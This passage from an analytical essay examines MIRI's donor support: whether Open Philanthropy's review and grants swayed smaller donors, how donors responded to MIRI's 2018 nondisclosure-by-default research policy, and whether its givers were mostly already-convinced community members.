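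MIRI also found that small, medium, large and very large donors had all increased their giving in similar proportions since 2015. If the review had badly damaged support, some sign of it should appear in these figures. However, MIRI could not know how much the same people would have given without the review.

Two large gifts make the comparison between years even less certain. MIRI's income from sources other than Open Philanthropy rose 13% in 2016. Without Blake Borgeson's $300,000 gift, it fell 6%. Without both his gift and an anonymous $219,000 gift from 2015, it rose 9%. Any effect of the review on ordinary donors could easily be smaller than these differences.

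The changed calendar explains the slow fundraiser equally well, since many supporters were used to giving in December. The review, the grant, the new paper and the new schedule all came within a few weeks, so one year's figures are not enough to separate their effects. A second fall drive without a critical review would have helped distinguish them, but MIRI did not hold one.

### Following Open Philanthropy

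If smaller donors were following Open Philanthropy, their number should have grown after its much larger grant in October 2017. MIRI did gain donors that year. But cryptocurrency prices peaked within a few months of the grant, and the poker players ran their matching campaign in December. Either could have brought in donors who paid no attention to Open Philanthropy.

The prediction was less accurate in 2019. Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI another large grant that February, but the December fundraiser attracted fewer donors than the year before. A rise in anonymous giving may have exaggerated the fall, but nothing suggests the grant brought in a new group of supporters.

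Lewis changed his mind about MIRI after Open Philanthropy did. He had bet Shulman $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review would not be more favorable to MIRI's research. Lewis lost, and Shulman had the money sent to MIRI. Lewis took the result as a sign that MIRI was doing better than he had thought.

Outsiders could not easily check the judgment behind the 2017 grant. In early 2018 a critic asked Open Philanthropy how it had evaluated MIRI, noting that the logical induction paper had not yet appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. Open Philanthropy replied that it had relied largely on one expert's reasoning and did not have permission to share that reasoning or the expert's name.

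Dewey had advised donors in 2016 not to treat Open Philanthropy's funding as decisive, and Mowshowitz thought small donors were most useful when they added information of their own. Beckstead saw more merit in relying on others. If people knew someone likely to make a better decision, he advised letting that person choose, and he offered himself as a possibility.

### Nondisclosure and donors' trust

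In November 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most new results private unless it explicitly decided to release them. This policy of nondisclosure by default took away much of the evidence donors could inspect, so it is a partial test of whether donors gave because of visible results or because they trusted the staff.

MIRI defended the policy by arguing that some ideas useful for alignment might also help others build powerful AI sooner. It also thought that researchers would think more freely if they did not have to consider whether each new idea was safe to publish. Writing for outsiders also took a lot of time, and Soares had named the time spent drafting papers as one of MIRI's main mistakes of 2016.

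Anna Salamon, a member of MIRI's board, had made a related argument in December 2016, speaking for herself. She thought alignment researchers did not yet agree on what good work looked like, so funders' judgments were unreliable. Researchers with secure funding might waste more time on average, she argued, but would be freer to attempt the unusual work that mattered most. She distinguished between explaining research already under way, which she favored, and choosing research because it would be easy to explain. Cotton-Barratt agreed with the distinction but suspected that MIRI put too little effort into explaining its existing work.

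Nondisclosure also ended a useful form of accountability. MIRI had published predictions of its progress in each research area and scored itself against them. For 2018, its published work fell short of the predictions in three of five categories and matched them in the other two. MIRI cautioned that these scores no longer represented its overall progress, because it had kept more of its research private than expected. It made no public predictions for 2019.

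MIRI's income of more than $5 million in 2018 is weak evidence of how donors reacted to the secrecy policy, because about $4.3 million had arrived by November 25, around the time of the announcement. MIRI had 108 fewer donors in 2018 than in 2017, but its December drive had only 10 fewer. Nearly all of the fall was therefore among people who gave only outside the drive, most of them probably before the announcement. The drive also passed its first target, so secrecy did not cause an immediate collapse in support.

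Hoskin, however, stopped giving. In his December 2018 review, he wrote that he could not donate "in good faith" while MIRI disclosed so little, and that it already had a large budget and ample reserves. He planned to give instead to the Center for Human-Compatible AI and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small research group.

Hoskin agreed with MIRI that dangerous results might have to stay secret, and that donors who refused to pay for secret work could push researchers into publishing it. But he thought an organization might also publish nothing because it had found nothing, enjoyed believing that it had important secrets, or was doing something wrong. He suggested that major donors could read the private work and vouch for it to everyone else. If MIRI had such an arrangement, it had not told him.

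He repeated the argument in 2019, warning that talented teams had often spent years on "pointless stuff in splendid isolation". One reader replied that secrecy had changed little, because hardly anyone outside MIRI had checked its work when it was public. Another gave a strong answer to this by pointing to Open Philanthropy, a major funder that had thought poorly of the research before reading the logical induction paper and had then given much more. A MIRI-funded researcher took a middle position, saying donors could fairly judge an organization by its public output but should not rule it out just because some of its work was private.

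By the end of 2019, several donors had told MIRI that they disagreed with the policy or no longer had enough information to compare MIRI with other charities. In that December's fundraising appeal, MIRI (2019) could offer some published papers, the backgrounds of its new staff and descriptions of individual researchers' work. Donors had to rely mostly on Soares's impressions to judge the private research. He reported that progress had been slower than expected and that he was disappointed not to have more exciting results, but that he felt steadily less confused about the problem.

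Hoskin gave this report little weight because he thought such statements reflected the optimism of an organization's leaders more than their achievements. The first reader was reassured that Soares had admitted disappointment while asking for money. His admission is some evidence of honesty, but a donor could not use it to judge whether the research was worth $6 million a year.

Hoskin's own gifts were a small part of MIRI's income, but his opinion had a wider audience. *A Maximally Lazy Guide To Giving To Charity In 2019* (2019), on Scott Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex, sent readers to Hoskin's review and told those who only wanted his favorites to search for the word "conclusions". Hoskin had written his 2018 decisions in a simple cipher so that people would think for themselves first.

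Secrecy may have reduced donations, but the amount can be estimated only roughly. If Open Philanthropy paid about $2.6 million in 2019, contributions from everyone else fell from about $3.7 million in 2018, by MIRI's own total, to about $2 million. The Canadian ether investor and the Long-Term Future Fund account for about $1.5 million of that decline. Both had made their large gifts before the announcement, and the investor had given no sign of planning another. The remaining decline, from secrecy and every other cause, including the loss of matching money, is only about $200,000, or about $650,000 using the higher 2018 total on MIRI's tax return.

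Large donors still supported MIRI after it stopped publishing most of its work. Contributions reached a new high in 2020, and the two large cryptocurrency gifts of 2021 came more than two years after it announced the change. Nondisclosure probably did more to discourage people who compared charities by their published research, most of whom could give only modest sums.

### Donors who were already convinced

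Many of the donors who explained their gifts belonged to a community that already took MIRI's concerns seriously. Muehlhauser had run the organization, Hoskin had been a summer fellow there under its old name, and Cotton-Barratt knew several of its staff. Mowshowitz acknowledged that most of his friends came from the community around Yudkowsky's writing and that he had met his wife at one of its meetups. Even Open Philanthropy's review had some ties to this community. Hoskin found the review's disclosures painful to read because he thought analysts should not live with the people they were assessing.

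The growth in gifts is questionable evidence that MIRI had become more credible. Someone who studied its papers but was never persuaded that AI might endanger humanity was unlikely to donate. Gifts from the same community could have grown because its members became richer or more numerous, even if no outsider had changed their mind about MIRI.

The objection has less force when donors chose between organizations working on the same problem. *2016 Donations* reports giving more to FHI than to MIRI, while Hoskin preferred MIRI that year. Concern about AI alone cannot explain the difference. Cotton-Barratt's gift is less informative here because he worked at FHI and, as Hoskin pointed out, donating to his own employer would have been inappropriate.

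Hoskin's later decision to stop giving is particularly informative because it went against his sympathies. He had friends at MIRI, had supported it for years and still accepted the case for working on AI safety.
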